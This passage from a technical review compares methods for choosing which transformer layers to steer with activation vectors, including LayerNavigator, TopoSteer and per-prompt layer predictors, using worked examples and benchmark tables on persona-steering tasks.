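Two recent methods avoid these tests by scoring each layer from the activations already recorded to build the steering vectors. In *LayerNavigator*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) give a layer a high score if the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart there and the differences within the contrastive pairs point in similar directions. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) argue that these two properties are incomplete, and they measure how widely the pairs' differences spread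 out. In one model, one method's scores favor steering around two thirds of the way up, while the other's favor steering at the very end.

### LayerNavigator: separation plus consistency

LayerNavigator's score for a layer is

S = D + C

D stands for discriminability, which is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering direction. It is the variance between the classes divided by the total variance, so it lies between 0 and 1. C stands for consistency, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference in activations for each pair.

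The three pairs in the earlier toy example had differences of (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), with an average of v = (2, 1). To measure positions along v, double the first number of each activation and add the second. The true answers then score 7, 13 and 10, and the false ones 3, 6 and 6. The class averages are 10 and 5, each 2.5 away from the overall average, so the variance between classes is 2.5² = 6.25. The variance within classes is 4. Therefore

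D = 6.25 / (6.25 + 4) = 0.61

The three differences have cosine similarities of 0.89, 0.99 and 0.80 to v, so C is 0.89 and the layer's score is 1.5. In practice, LayerNavigator first standardises each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, so that a few large ones don't dominate the result. It then ranks the layers and steers at the top K, where K is the layer budget.

D is closely related to probe accuracy, and neither can show whether steering at a layer will change the output. C addresses a different problem, which is that the average of the pairs may suit few of them if they point in very different directions.

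Sun and colleagues report that LayerNavigator aligns models better than existing ways of choosing layers and adds almost no computation. Nguyen and colleagues built on LayerNavigator's published code and used the method as their main baseline, so their study gives a second set of results for it.

### TopoSteer: the length of a tree

TopoSteer starts from the same pairs but uses only the difference within each pair. For each layer, it treats these differences as N points, one per pair, and computes their minimum spanning tree, the set of straight lines that connects all the points with the smallest total length. That length is the layer's score, and TopoSteer steers at the K layers with the highest scores.

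In the toy example, (2, 0) and (3, 1) are 1.41 apart, and the other two distances are both 2.24. Two lines connect three points, so the tree's length is 1.41 + 2.24 = 3.65. With 700 pairs, the program computes 244,650 distances per layer, but it doesn't need to run the language model again.

The name comes from topology. If a ball grows around each point, separate clusters merge when their balls touch. The length of each line in the tree is the distance between points at which two clusters merge.

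To show how the two scores can conflict, Nguyen and colleagues keep the class averages fixed and multiply every activation's distance from its class average by σ. If B is the variance between classes and W the variance within them, then

D = B / (B + σ²W)

while the tree's length is proportional to σ. With B and W both equal to 1, doubling the spread lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles the length of the tree. The same change has these effects in the toy example:

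| | Original spread | Doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) | (2, −1), (4, 1), (0, 3) |
| Steering vector | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Discriminability, D | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Consistency, C | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| LayerNavigator's score | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| TopoSteer's score | 3.65 | 7.30 |

If these were two layers of one model, LayerNavigator would select the first and TopoSteer the second. Real layers differ in many other ways, so the theorem doesn't imply that the methods always select different layers.

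### Why would a longer tree be better?

The argument for TopoSteer doesn't explain why it selects layers where the pairs' differences are spread out. Nguyen and colleagues point out that mean-difference steering replaces all the pairs' differences with their average, so it matters how well the average represents them. This would seem to favour layers where every difference is close to the average.

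An appendix gives a partial answer. Suppose half of the pairs differ by about (4, 0) and the other half by about (0, 4). Their average, (2, 2), is far from both groups. A cloud split into two tight clumps like this has a shorter tree than a single mass with the same overall scatter. In a simulation with 40 points, the split cloud's tree was 58% as long. TopoSteer therefore correctly ranks the unsplit cloud higher.

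But two layers rarely have the same scatter. When each simulated clump instead had as much internal scatter as the whole unsplit cloud, the split cloud had the longer tree once the classes were far enough apart, so TopoSteer would choose the wrong layer. As a safeguard, TopoSteer also reports the longest line's share of the tree's length, which is higher for split clouds. Nguyen and colleagues don't give this share for the layers in their main results.

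The score also doesn't measure the steering vector. Adding the same amount to every difference moves the whole cloud without changing the tree, so a layer where the average difference is zero could still get a high score. Standardisation makes this worse because it divides each number by its standard deviation over both classes. That standard deviation is larger when the classes are far apart, so greater separation shrinks the tree. If the class averages are two within-class standard deviations apart in every number, the tree is 29% shorter than it would be if each number were divided by its within-class standard deviation alone. Some of the conflict with LayerNavigator therefore comes from standardisation.

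A more intuitive reason to prefer long trees is that differences may spread out as the model relates the answer to the question. The persona tasks in this study use pairs that end in "Yes" or "No". At the first layer of Llama-8B, the differences form two tiny clumps, one for questions where "Yes" matches the behaviour and one for questions where "No" does. These clumps grow with depth. A long tree could therefore mark a layer where the model has combined the answer with its context, but it could also just mark a late layer, whether or not steering works there.

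### Five models and six personas

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The six behaviours were conscientiousness, following a religion, self-awareness, self-improvement, building alliances and maximising one's impact. For each behaviour, they used about 700 pairs to compute the vectors and scores, and 100 other questions for testing. They measured the average probability the model gave to the answer that matches the behaviour.

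They also tested three alternatives. The first ranks layers by D alone, and the second picks random layers from the middle third of the model. The third is a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so that only the spread of directions counts. All the methods added the same mean-difference vectors with a strength of 1. These are the results for steering a single layer, in percent, averaged over the six behaviours:

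| Model | Unsteered | D alone | Random middle layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 72.79 | 70.46 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 79.73 | 80.04 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 61.12 | 63.88 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.91 | 85.58 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 82.78 | 83.10 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |

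On Llama-8B, TopoSteer gained almost 6 points over the unsteered model, while steering at a random middle layer gained 2.4. On Qwen-7B, every method scored between 85.58% and 85.91%, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. Steering itself had little effect on Qwen-7B, perhaps because the model already gave the matching answer most of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues write that TopoSteer beats LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which cover five models with budgets of one, two and three layers. That count matches the unit-length variant's record of 10 wins, 4 losses and a tie. The standard version, which the paper presents as the method, has 7 wins, 7 losses and a tie.

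Averages over all 15 settings, computed from the published scores, show how much depends on one model:

| Method | All five models (%) | Without Qwen-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3 | 78.1 |
| D alone | 77.1 | 81.6 |
| Random middle layers | 77.5 | 81.2 |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| TopoSteer | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 81.5 | 82.8 |

On models other than Qwen-3B, random layers from the middle third came within two points of the best method. Steering raised the average by at least three points, so most of the benefit came from steering at reasonable layers, and using a score to choose them added a little more. Some of the differences may be noise, since an average over six sets of 100 questions can have a standard error of up to 2 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all the methods were tested on the same questions.

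TopoSteer averaged 78.9%, compared with 81.3% for a method that chooses layers separately for each input. Nguyen and colleagues also tested many other topological scores, steering at up to five layers, and kept the best combination for each model and behaviour. These combinations matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, by 4 points on average. But the team chose them using the test questions, which inflates the result, and no single score was best in every case.

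Another study is more favourable to separation. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, report that the discriminability index d′ reliably identifies the best layer. In its usual form, d′ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within classes. For two classes of equal size,

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

In the toy example, d′ is 5/2 = 2.5, which gives the same D of 0.61. The two measures therefore rank layers in the same order if they are computed from the same activations along the same direction. The disagreement may be due to which models were tested. Choosing layers by D alone made Qwen-3B perform worse than no steering, but worked slightly better than choosing random middle layers in the other four models.

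### The last three layers of Qwen-3B

Qwen-3B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. With a budget of one, the unit-length variant picked layer 35, the last, for all six behaviours. LayerNavigator picked layers 21 to 25, at relative depths of 61% to 72%. The table shows the results with a budget of three:

| Behaviour | Unsteered (%) | Random middle layers (%) | LayerNavigator (%) | TopoSteer, unit length (%) |
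|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 69.41 | 68.96 | 51.58 (layers 21–23) | 84.86 (layers 33–35) |
| Religion | 59.95 | 55.03 | 50.14 (21–23) | 68.83 (33–35) |
| Self-improvement | 62.58 | 58.70 | 72.09 (22–24) | 81.49 (30, 34, 35) |
| Self-awareness | 57.36 | 55.68 | 82.96 (24–26) | 81.69 (33–35) |
| Alliance building | 75.38 | 74.93 | 80.73 (22–24) | 87.36 (33–35) |
| Impact | 60.51 | 56.02 | 59.73 (22–24) | 74.02 (26, 30, 35) |

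Among studies that steer with averaged vectors, this is the clearest result in favour of late layers. Steering the last three layers improved all six behaviours and beat LayerNavigator's choice on five. Random layers from the middle third lowered the score every time, so LayerNavigator's choice of layers can't be the only problem. On self-awareness, though, layers 24 to 26 worked as well as the last three.

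The gap of 33 points on conscientiousness is partly the result of steering too hard in the middle. Different budgets and methods happened to select several combinations of the same layers, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Layers steered | Conscientiousness (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.41 |
| 21 | 61.27 |
| 23 | 73.56 |
| 35 | 77.87 |
| 22 and 23 | 62.26 |
| 34 and 35 | 82.35 |
| 21, 22 and 23 | 51.58 |
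| 33, 34 and 35 | 84.86 |

Steering layer 23 alone improved the score to within about 4 points of the last layer's. Adding layers 22 and 21 lowered it by 22 points. Each of the three layers receives its vector at full strength, and the residual stream carries the earlier vectors forward, so the combined shift is up to about three times as large. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also score near 50% if "Yes" and "No" matched equally often.

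A lower strength might therefore have worked better in the middle layers, but every method used a strength of 1. Perplexity, which is higher when the text is less fluent, also suggests that this was too strong for Qwen-3B. Averaged over the six behaviours, the model's perplexity rose from 4.8 without steering to 9.7 with LayerNavigator's three layers and 8.6 with the late ones. In the two Llama models, the same strength barely changed perplexity. Steering Qwen-3B's late layers towards conscientiousness still left its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 67.19%.

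It is surprising that the last layer works at all in this test, because a vector added at its output should gain little on average unless the unsteered model already leans towards "Yes" or "No". The same reasoning applies to "A" and "B" in the CAA sweep.

Suppose the log odds of "Yes" are 3 on questions where "Yes" matches the behaviour and 1 on questions where "No" does. The model gives the matching answer a probability of 95% in the first case and 27% in the second, or 61% on average. A vector that lowers the log odds of "Yes" by 2 on every question brings both probabilities to 73%. The average rises by 12 points because the vector removes a bias toward "Yes", but the model is no better at distinguishing which answer matches the behaviour.

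Something like this may explain much of the late-layer result. The rescaling step after the last layer could also contribute by sharpening or flattening the model's preferences. The gain appears for all six behaviours, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but the behaviours share a model and a question format and could also share a bias. Separate scores for the "Yes" and "No" questions would help settle this, as would ratings of written answers. Until then, the result is good evidence that the last layers can be the best place to raise this score, but only weak evidence that a persona should be added there.

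It is also unclear how much the tree helped to find them. With a budget of three, standard TopoSteer chose layers 21 to 23 for conscientiousness, the same layers as LayerNavigator, and got the same 51.58%. The unit-length variant chose the last layer for every behaviour, so always picking the last layer would have done equally well with a budget of one. LayerNavigator's consistency term alone would have chosen layer 34 for self-improvement and alliance building, but the discriminability term moved the choice to layer 23.

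### Steering several layers at once or one after another

Both methods normally compute all their vectors and scores from the unsteered model, then steer the chosen layers all at the same time. A vector added at layer 12 changes the activations at every later layer, so a score computed beforehand for layer 20 may no longer be accurate.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried steering sequentially. They add a vector at the best layer and run all the training pairs through the steered model. They then recompute every vector and score from the new activations, choose the best remaining layer, and repeat. Choosing three layers this way takes three passes through the training pairs instead of one.

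The extra work of sequential steering brought little or no improvement on average. For budgets of two and three layers, LayerNavigator scored 79.4% with simultaneous steering and 79.5% with sequential steering. TopoSteer fell from 79.3% to 78.9%, and its unit-length variant fell from 82.6% to 81.9%. Individual results changed more than the averages. For example, the unit-length variant lost 4 points on Llama-3B with three layers, while LayerNavigator gained 1.3 points on Qwen-7B.

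The effect is probably small because steering adds the same vector to the activations of both texts in a pair. If later layers pass this vector on unchanged, it cancels when the program subtracts one activation from the other, and the differences stay the same. Only changes that depend on the text remain after the subtraction. The similar results suggest that these changes were usually too small to affect the choice of layers, at least at this steering strength.

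Steering more layers didn't always help. LayerNavigator's average over the five models rose from 77.7% with one layer to 79.9% with two, then fell to 78.9% with three. On Llama-3B, adding the third layer lowered its score by 6 points. Sun and colleagues argue that steering several layers could give stronger control than steering one, and adding a second layer usually did help. But each extra layer also adds a full-strength vector, so these results don't show whether the gain comes from spreading the change across layers or from the greater total strength. A fairer comparison would keep the total strength the same for one, two and three layers.

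### When someone rewords the text

LayerNavigator computes its scores from example texts, so the scores are only useful if similar texts give similar results. Le and Le (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*. They used programs that search for small changes to a text, such as synonyms or altered letters, that keep its meaning but make a model respond differently. When they ran LayerNavigator on example texts changed in this way, the highest-scoring layer moved by up to 17 positions, which would be more than a third of the depth of even a 48-layer model.

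This is the largest shift in a study of five models and six personas, and the rewordings came from programs designed to do damage. Ordinary typos may cause smaller shifts. The figure is also for the layer where the score peaks, which may not be the layer where steering works best. If a score is nearly flat across many layers, a tiny change can move its peak a long way, and steering at the new peak might work about as well as at the old one.

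Le and Le also computed steering vectors from the reworded texts. With these vectors, mean-difference steering recovered some of its effect on reworded questions in the medium and large models, but LayerNavigator consistently failed to find the layer where the vectors worked best. Someone who expects messy input therefore has a reason to test at least a few layers directly instead of relying on the score.

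TopoSteer has a mathematical guarantee that small changes in the activations can only change its score slightly. If rewording moves each pair's difference by at most ε, the length of the tree changes by at most 2(N − 1)ε, or an average of at most 2ε for each of its lines. But a small change can still reorder layers with similar scores, and the guarantee doesn't rule out a large change in score if rewording changes the activations a lot. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a test with reworded texts.

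## Choosing a different layer for each input

LayerNavigator and TopoSteer pick layers once for each behaviour and use the same layers for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, argue that no single layer is best for all prompts. For example, steering a model towards positive opinions might involve ideas about acting when the user asks about a film, and ideas about flavour when the user asks about a restaurant. A model may represent those ideas in different layers.

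They first prove that this can happen, using a made-up model with two steerable layers and four possible inputs. The table gives each input's score for the target behaviour, where higher is better:

| Input | Unsteered | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The steering vector at layer 1 is (1, −6), and between the layers the model replaces negative numbers with zero. Input 1 starts as (1, −32), so its second number becomes zero with or without steering, and the only remaining effect of steering is the useful increase in the first number. Input 2 starts as (1, 16), and steering lowers its second number to 10, a loss that outweighs the gain in the first number. Gadgil and colleagues chose these numbers to produce the effect, so the proof doesn't show how often it occurs in real models.

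### Labelling prompts with their best layer

To find out, they used 13 sets of 1,000 two-option questions about personas and AI risk, such as narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal. For each question, they steered at every layer with seven strengths α between −1.5 and 1.5. At each strength, they recorded the log probability of the answer matching the target behavior minus that of the other answer. The slope of a straight line fitted to these differences against α is the question's "steerability" at that layer. If the difference is 0.5 at α = −1, 2 at α = 0 and 3.5 at α = 1, the slope is 1.5, so each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 4.5. If the slope is negative, increasing α lowers those odds.

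The layer with the highest slope becomes the question's label. Gadgil and colleagues then train a small network to predict the label from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the prompt's meaning. At inference, the program embeds the new prompt, predicts a layer and adds that layer's vector there. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this increased the time per response from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds. The sweep took seven hours per behaviour, but choosing the best fixed layer requires the same sweep.

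The best layer varied a lot from question to question. On average, 24 of Llama's 32 layers were best for at least one training question, as were 35 of the 40 layers in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. A question's best layer was typically 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 away in Qwen. The best fixed layer was usually 11 or 13 in Llama and 21 or 31 in Qwen. Layer 31 is a late layer in Qwen, at 78% depth.

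### What the predictor gains

Gadgil and colleagues tested the usual mean-difference vector and vectors from Learn to Steer, which, like TruthFlow, trains a network to compute a different vector for each prompt. The table shows average steerability across the 13 behaviours and, in brackets, the share of questions that steering moved in the right direction.

| Model | Vector | Best fixed layer | Predicted layer |
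|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mean-difference | 1.26 (75%) | 1.50 (85%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Computed per prompt | 2.10 (90%) | 2.36 (92%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Mean-difference | 1.49 (83%) | 1.68 (85%) |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Computed per prompt | 1.89 (88%) | 2.07 (92%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Mean-difference | 0.23 (52%) | 0.99 (78%) |
| Qwen3-32B | Computed per prompt | 0.87 (78%) | 0.98 (80%) |

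Both columns draw on the same sweep, so the comparison is a fair test of choosing a layer for each prompt. The predicted layer did better every time, and it also did better on average when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour. In the two smaller models, though, changing the vector for each prompt helped more than changing the layer. In Qwen3-32B, the two changes helped about equally, and combining them gave almost no further improvement.

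With mean-difference vectors, the predictor raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen-1.5. If it had always found the best layer, the gains would have been 55% and 86%. Those larger figures are an upper limit and weak evidence by themselves, since the best of 32 layers for a question can never score below the fixed one. The predictor can still help when it misses the best layer, because a question's second- or third-best layer also beat the fixed layer on average. The fourth-best didn't, so the fixed layer was a fairly good choice for a typical question.

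### Truthfulness

For TruthfulQA, Gadgil and colleagues compared the log probability of the best reference answer with that of a randomly chosen false one, and measured the slope as before. They didn't report MC1 or True\*Info.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, choosing the layer for each input raised steerability from 0.72 to 0.83 with mean-difference vectors and from 0.89 to 3.18 with per-prompt vectors. With per-prompt vectors, though, the share of questions on which steering moved the model towards the truth rose only from 69% to 71%. The steerability score adds up log probabilities over every token in an answer, so large changes on a few questions can dominate the average. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-32B with mean-difference vectors, where steerability rose from 0.34 to 1.97 and that share rose from 52% to 77%.

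With per-prompt vectors, choosing a layer for each input slightly lowered Qwen-1.5's score, from 2.72 to 2.58. With mean-difference vectors, Qwen's published scores are identical to Llama's, probably because of a copying error. The Qwen row is probably the wrong one, because when the prompts contained extra text, Qwen's fixed-layer scores were between 1.09 and 1.39, while Llama's stayed close to 0.7.

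GPT-5.5 rated the steered models' written answers as fluent and coherent as the unsteered ones. Nobody rated whether they were true.

### Several layers per prompt

Gadgil and colleagues also tried steering at the two layers the predictor ranked highest. On the two-option questions in Llama, this raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 with mean-difference vectors but halved it with per-prompt vectors. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) developed the idea into a method called W2S-Multi. They tested it with mean-difference vectors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about six persona traits, which did not include truthfulness.

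Finding the best three layers for a question requires trying every possible set. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that a greedy shortcut recovers most of the gain from this full search. It steers at each layer alone, then picks the three layers with the largest individual effects. This takes 32 runs and gave 93–100% of the full search's gain on Llama's six traits, and 68–98% on Aya's. The layers that have an effect are mostly between 13 and 19, where the steering vectors are similar, so one layer can often replace another. The full search also often chose one of the bottom three layers, where steering has almost no effect, as its third layer.

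Neither search can run in normal use, because both need the correct answer. For the trait "desire to create allies", the matching answer to "I work best with others who share my goal" is Yes, and the matching answer to "I hate helping others" is No. The search keeps the layers that make the matching answer more likely, so someone has to supply that answer first. W2S-Multi replaces it with three parts:

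- **A layer ranker.** The program embeds the prompt and compresses the embedding to 25 numbers. A small network turns these into a score for each layer. In training, it learns to reproduce the layers' relative effects on questions with known answers.
- **A direction classifier.** A logistic regression on the same 25 numbers predicts whether Yes or No matches the trait. It doesn't reverse the steering vector. It only tells the next part which answer to measure.
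- **A stopping rule.** The program adds the vectors one layer at a time, in ranked order, and measures the probability of the predicted answer after each. It stops when a new layer adds less than 0.1 percentage points, or when the model becomes much less likely to answer Yes or No at all. It then keeps the number of layers that worked best. The limit is five layers if the unsteered model already favours the predicted answer, and three otherwise.

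### Fixed sets get worse as layers are added

The next table shows the average probability of the matching answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, computed from the published scores for the six traits at α = 1. Without steering, this probability was 77.6%. The "best-average" set contains the layers with the largest average effect on the test questions, an advantage no usable method would have. W2S-Multi uses a fixed number of layers here, without the stopping rule.

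| Layers steered | LayerNavigator (%) | Best-average fixed set (%) | W2S-Multi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 86.4 | 81.9 | 94.2 |

When steering one layer, choosing the layer separately for each prompt beats always using the layer with the best average by less than 2 points. The lead is 12 points when steering three layers, partly because steering the same three layers for every prompt starts to do harm. In Aya, W2S-Multi led by less than a point with three layers.

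Steering too many layers can also ruin the text. After each answer, Nelwan and Wicaksono had the model explain its choice in 200 tokens, and they counted a collapse whenever steering raised perplexity by more than 100. Of the 942 collapses, 915 came from one trait, the desire to create allies, in Llama at α = 1. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. The best-average set caused 227 collapses. LayerNavigator's sets caused none, but they also gained the least.

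In these collapses, the norm of the residual stream at the last layer was no larger than usual. Nelwan and Wicaksono think the combined vectors take up so much of the stream that little other information reaches the output, and the explanation turns into empty repetition.

The stopping rule reduces this damage but doesn't eliminate it. For the allies trait, it cut W2S-Multi's average rise in perplexity from 45 to 20, but also cut its gain in alignment from 16 points to 11. For Llama's other five traits, the results were similar to those from always steering three layers.

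### Choosing the layer or knowing the answer?

A prompt can reveal whether Yes or No is the matching answer, and a ranker that uses the prompt may pick up little more than that. This would still help it rank layers, because at some layers the mean-difference vectors still push the model towards a particular word. In Llama, the best-average set lowered the matching answer's probability on "No" questions but raised it by 10 to 19 points on "Yes" questions.

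Nelwan and Wicaksono tested for this by steering each question at the layers that worked best for a different question with the same answer. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from steering at three layers, again computed from the published results. It covers only questions on which the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99%.

| Layers used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
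|---|---|---|
| Best-average fixed set | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Best layers for another question with the same answer | 29.0 | 14.9 |
| W2S-Multi | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best layers for this question | 32.5 | 21.7 |

A question's own layers beat borrowed ones for all six traits in both models, so the best layers depend on more than the answer. But W2S-Multi captures little of this extra benefit. In Llama, borrowed layers account for about 80% of W2S-Multi's lead over the fixed set, and in Aya it has almost no lead. Using one fixed set for "Yes" questions and another for "No" questions might work nearly as well, though nobody has tried it. The predictor in *Where to Steer* could also be learning the matching letter, and Gadgil and colleagues didn't run a comparable test.

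Another part of W2S-Multi's advantage comes from not changing answers that were already good. Without steering, Llama already gave the matching answer a probability of at least 99% on 42% of its test questions, and Aya did so on 80%. Steering can hardly improve these answers but can make them worse. With five layers, the best-average set turned 249 right answers wrong and only 228 wrong answers right. A method that chooses layers for each prompt can avoid this harm by picking a bottom layer where steering has no effect. On the questions with room to improve, W2S-Multi's lead over the best-average set was mostly not statistically significant.

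This test is also easy. The direction classifier identified the matching answer for 96.6% of the test questions without any steering, so a program that printed its prediction would score well. Steering is worthwhile only if the trait carries over to freely written text, which Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't measure.

Their results favour middle layers more than those in *Where to Steer* do. For each trait in Llama, the best single layer for a question with room to improve was always one of only three to seven layers. The best choice therefore varied between prompts mostly within a small group of layers.

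### Is the extra computation worth it?

Nguyen and colleagues compared W2S-Multi with TopoSteer on the same five models and six traits as in their main tests, steering one, two or three layers. W2S-Multi reached an average alignment of 81.25%, compared with 78.90% for TopoSteer. It had slightly higher perplexity (14.53 compared with 13.78), and its complete evaluation took 15.9 minutes per model instead of 8.4. Most of the extra time is spent steering at every layer for 200 labelled questions per trait. For a 32-layer model, this takes 6,600 runs per trait, including the unsteered ones.

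They used only the layer ranker, without the direction classifier or the stopping rule. They also compared it with the standard version of TopoSteer. The unit-length variant had about the same average as W2S-Multi:

| Model | TopoSteer (%) | TopoSteer, unit length (%) | W2S-Multi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 78.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama-8B | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-3B | 62.3 | 76.4 | 68.6 |
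| Qwen-7B | 85.9 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 83.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| Average | 78.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

W2S-Multi beat the unit-length variant on four of the five models but did much worse on Qwen-3B, where the last layers may have scored well by removing a bias towards "Yes" or "No". On Qwen-7B, W2S-Multi gained almost 4 points over the unsteered model, while none of the fixed layer choices had much effect.

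Unlike TopoSteer, W2S-Multi chooses layers for each prompt and learns from steering results on labelled questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a fixed set of layers chosen from the same results, so some of the gain may come from using those results to choose layers rather than from choosing them separately for each prompt.

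## Why the best layer differs between methods and models

The best layer for the methods described so far ranges from a third of the way up the model to the last layer. The table compares them. Papers number layers differently, so each depth could be off by a layer or so.

| Method and model | Edited part | Vector | Layer choice | Best relative depth | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, LLaMA-7B | 48 attention heads | Averaged | Probe accuracy | 44% (best head) | Probe accuracy |
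| TruthX, 12 models | One attention or FFN module | Auto-encoder | Sweep | 34–66% | MC1 |
| TruthFlow, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | One layer | Predicted for each question | Comparison of five layers | 38% | True\*Info |
| CAA, Llama-2-7B-Chat | One layer | Averaged | Sweep | 41% | Probability of the matching letter |
| BiPO, Llama-2-7B-Chat | One layer | Trained | CAA's layer, then a check of several layers | 47% | Control over personas |
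| BiPO, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | One layer | Trained | Comparison of nine layers, none above the middle | 39% | Rated written answers |
| Sinii and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One layer | Trained | Sweep | 34% | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Sinii and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One layer | Trained | Sweep | 57% | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Gadgil and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | One layer | Averaged | Sweep for each behaviour | 34% or 41% | Steerability |
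| Gadgil and colleagues, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | One layer | Averaged | Sweep for each behaviour | 53% or 78% | Steerability |
| LayerNavigator, Qwen-3B | One layer | Averaged | Separation and consistency | 61–72% (selected) | Probability of the matching answer |
| TopoSteer (unit length), Qwen-3B | One layer | Averaged | Length of the tree | 100% (selected) | Probability of the matching answer |

Most rows differ in several columns at once, so the table can't show why the best layer varies. Comparisons that keep the method fixed and change only the model are more informative. Sinii et al. and Gadgil et al. each made this comparison and found that the best layer was deeper in the Qwen model than in the Llama model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found the same pattern with CAA. The best layers were 11–13 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1 and 13–15 in Mistral, all at relative depths of about 35%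 to 52%. In Qwen2.5 they were layers 17–19 of 28, at 63–70%.

The best layer could depend on five things: how much computation remains after the edit, how large the activations are, how the researcher computed the vector, how the developer trained the model, and which behaviour and measure the study used. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of the vector, the behaviour and, in one pair of small models, the training. They have also measured how later layers weaken a change and how activations grow, but it is still a conjecture that either effect determines the best layer.

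### What later layers do to a change

A vector added early can influence many later computations, but these can also weaken or cancel it, while a vector added late has few layers left to influence. If both effects matter, the best layer should lie in between.

Several studies have observed the cancelling. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a single early layer with the weights of a linear probe. Probes detected the change at that layer, but it vanished within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When the study steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports something similar in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole text instead of adding one token at a time. After an edit at layer 6, probes in the final blocks gave almost the same readings as without it, unless the edit was extreme.

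This cancelling may be part of how the layers normally work. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), each layer partly corrects what the previous one added to the residual stream. The correction grows when researchers scale up the previous layer's output, but starts to weaken beyond about twice the normal size. A steering vector may therefore need to be larger than the next layers can correct. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that much of the first half of a model tends to erase what is already in the stream, while the second half has less influence on later computations. The model may therefore erase a vector added early, and a vector added late may have little left to influence.

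*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) compared an early, a middle and a late layer over a range of steering strengths and found that steering the early layer had more erratic effects.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measured the fading directly by subtracting the unsteered residual stream from the steered one and checking how much of the difference still pointed along the vector. This amount fell exponentially over later layers. The paper gives this as one reason late vectors fail to influence the output, but fading should affect early vectors more, since they pass through more layers. The paper's other reason, that too few layers remain to process a late vector, fits the failure of late vectors better.

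### Resistance to steering in a 70B model

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) also discuss the idea that later layers correct a change. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering it towards an unrelated topic. Their vectors came from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction.

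In 7.4% of responses, the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the vector was still active. The new attempt was better in about half of these restarts. Smaller models improved after a restart in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the five models in the study restarted in a total of 7,892 responses.

The SAE came from layer 50 of 80 (62.5% depth), but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33 (41%). They report that steering there gave higher-quality results and made the resistance easier to interpret. They suggest that an earlier edit leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it. They acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias, but they chose it before their main ablation experiments. In Gemma-2-27B, they tried layers at 48% and 74% depth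 and kept the earlier one because it produced more resistance.

"Better" here meant that the model resisted the vector more visibly. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour would usually want less resistance, so the study doesn't show that steering in the middle, at layer 33, gives stronger control than steering at layer 50.

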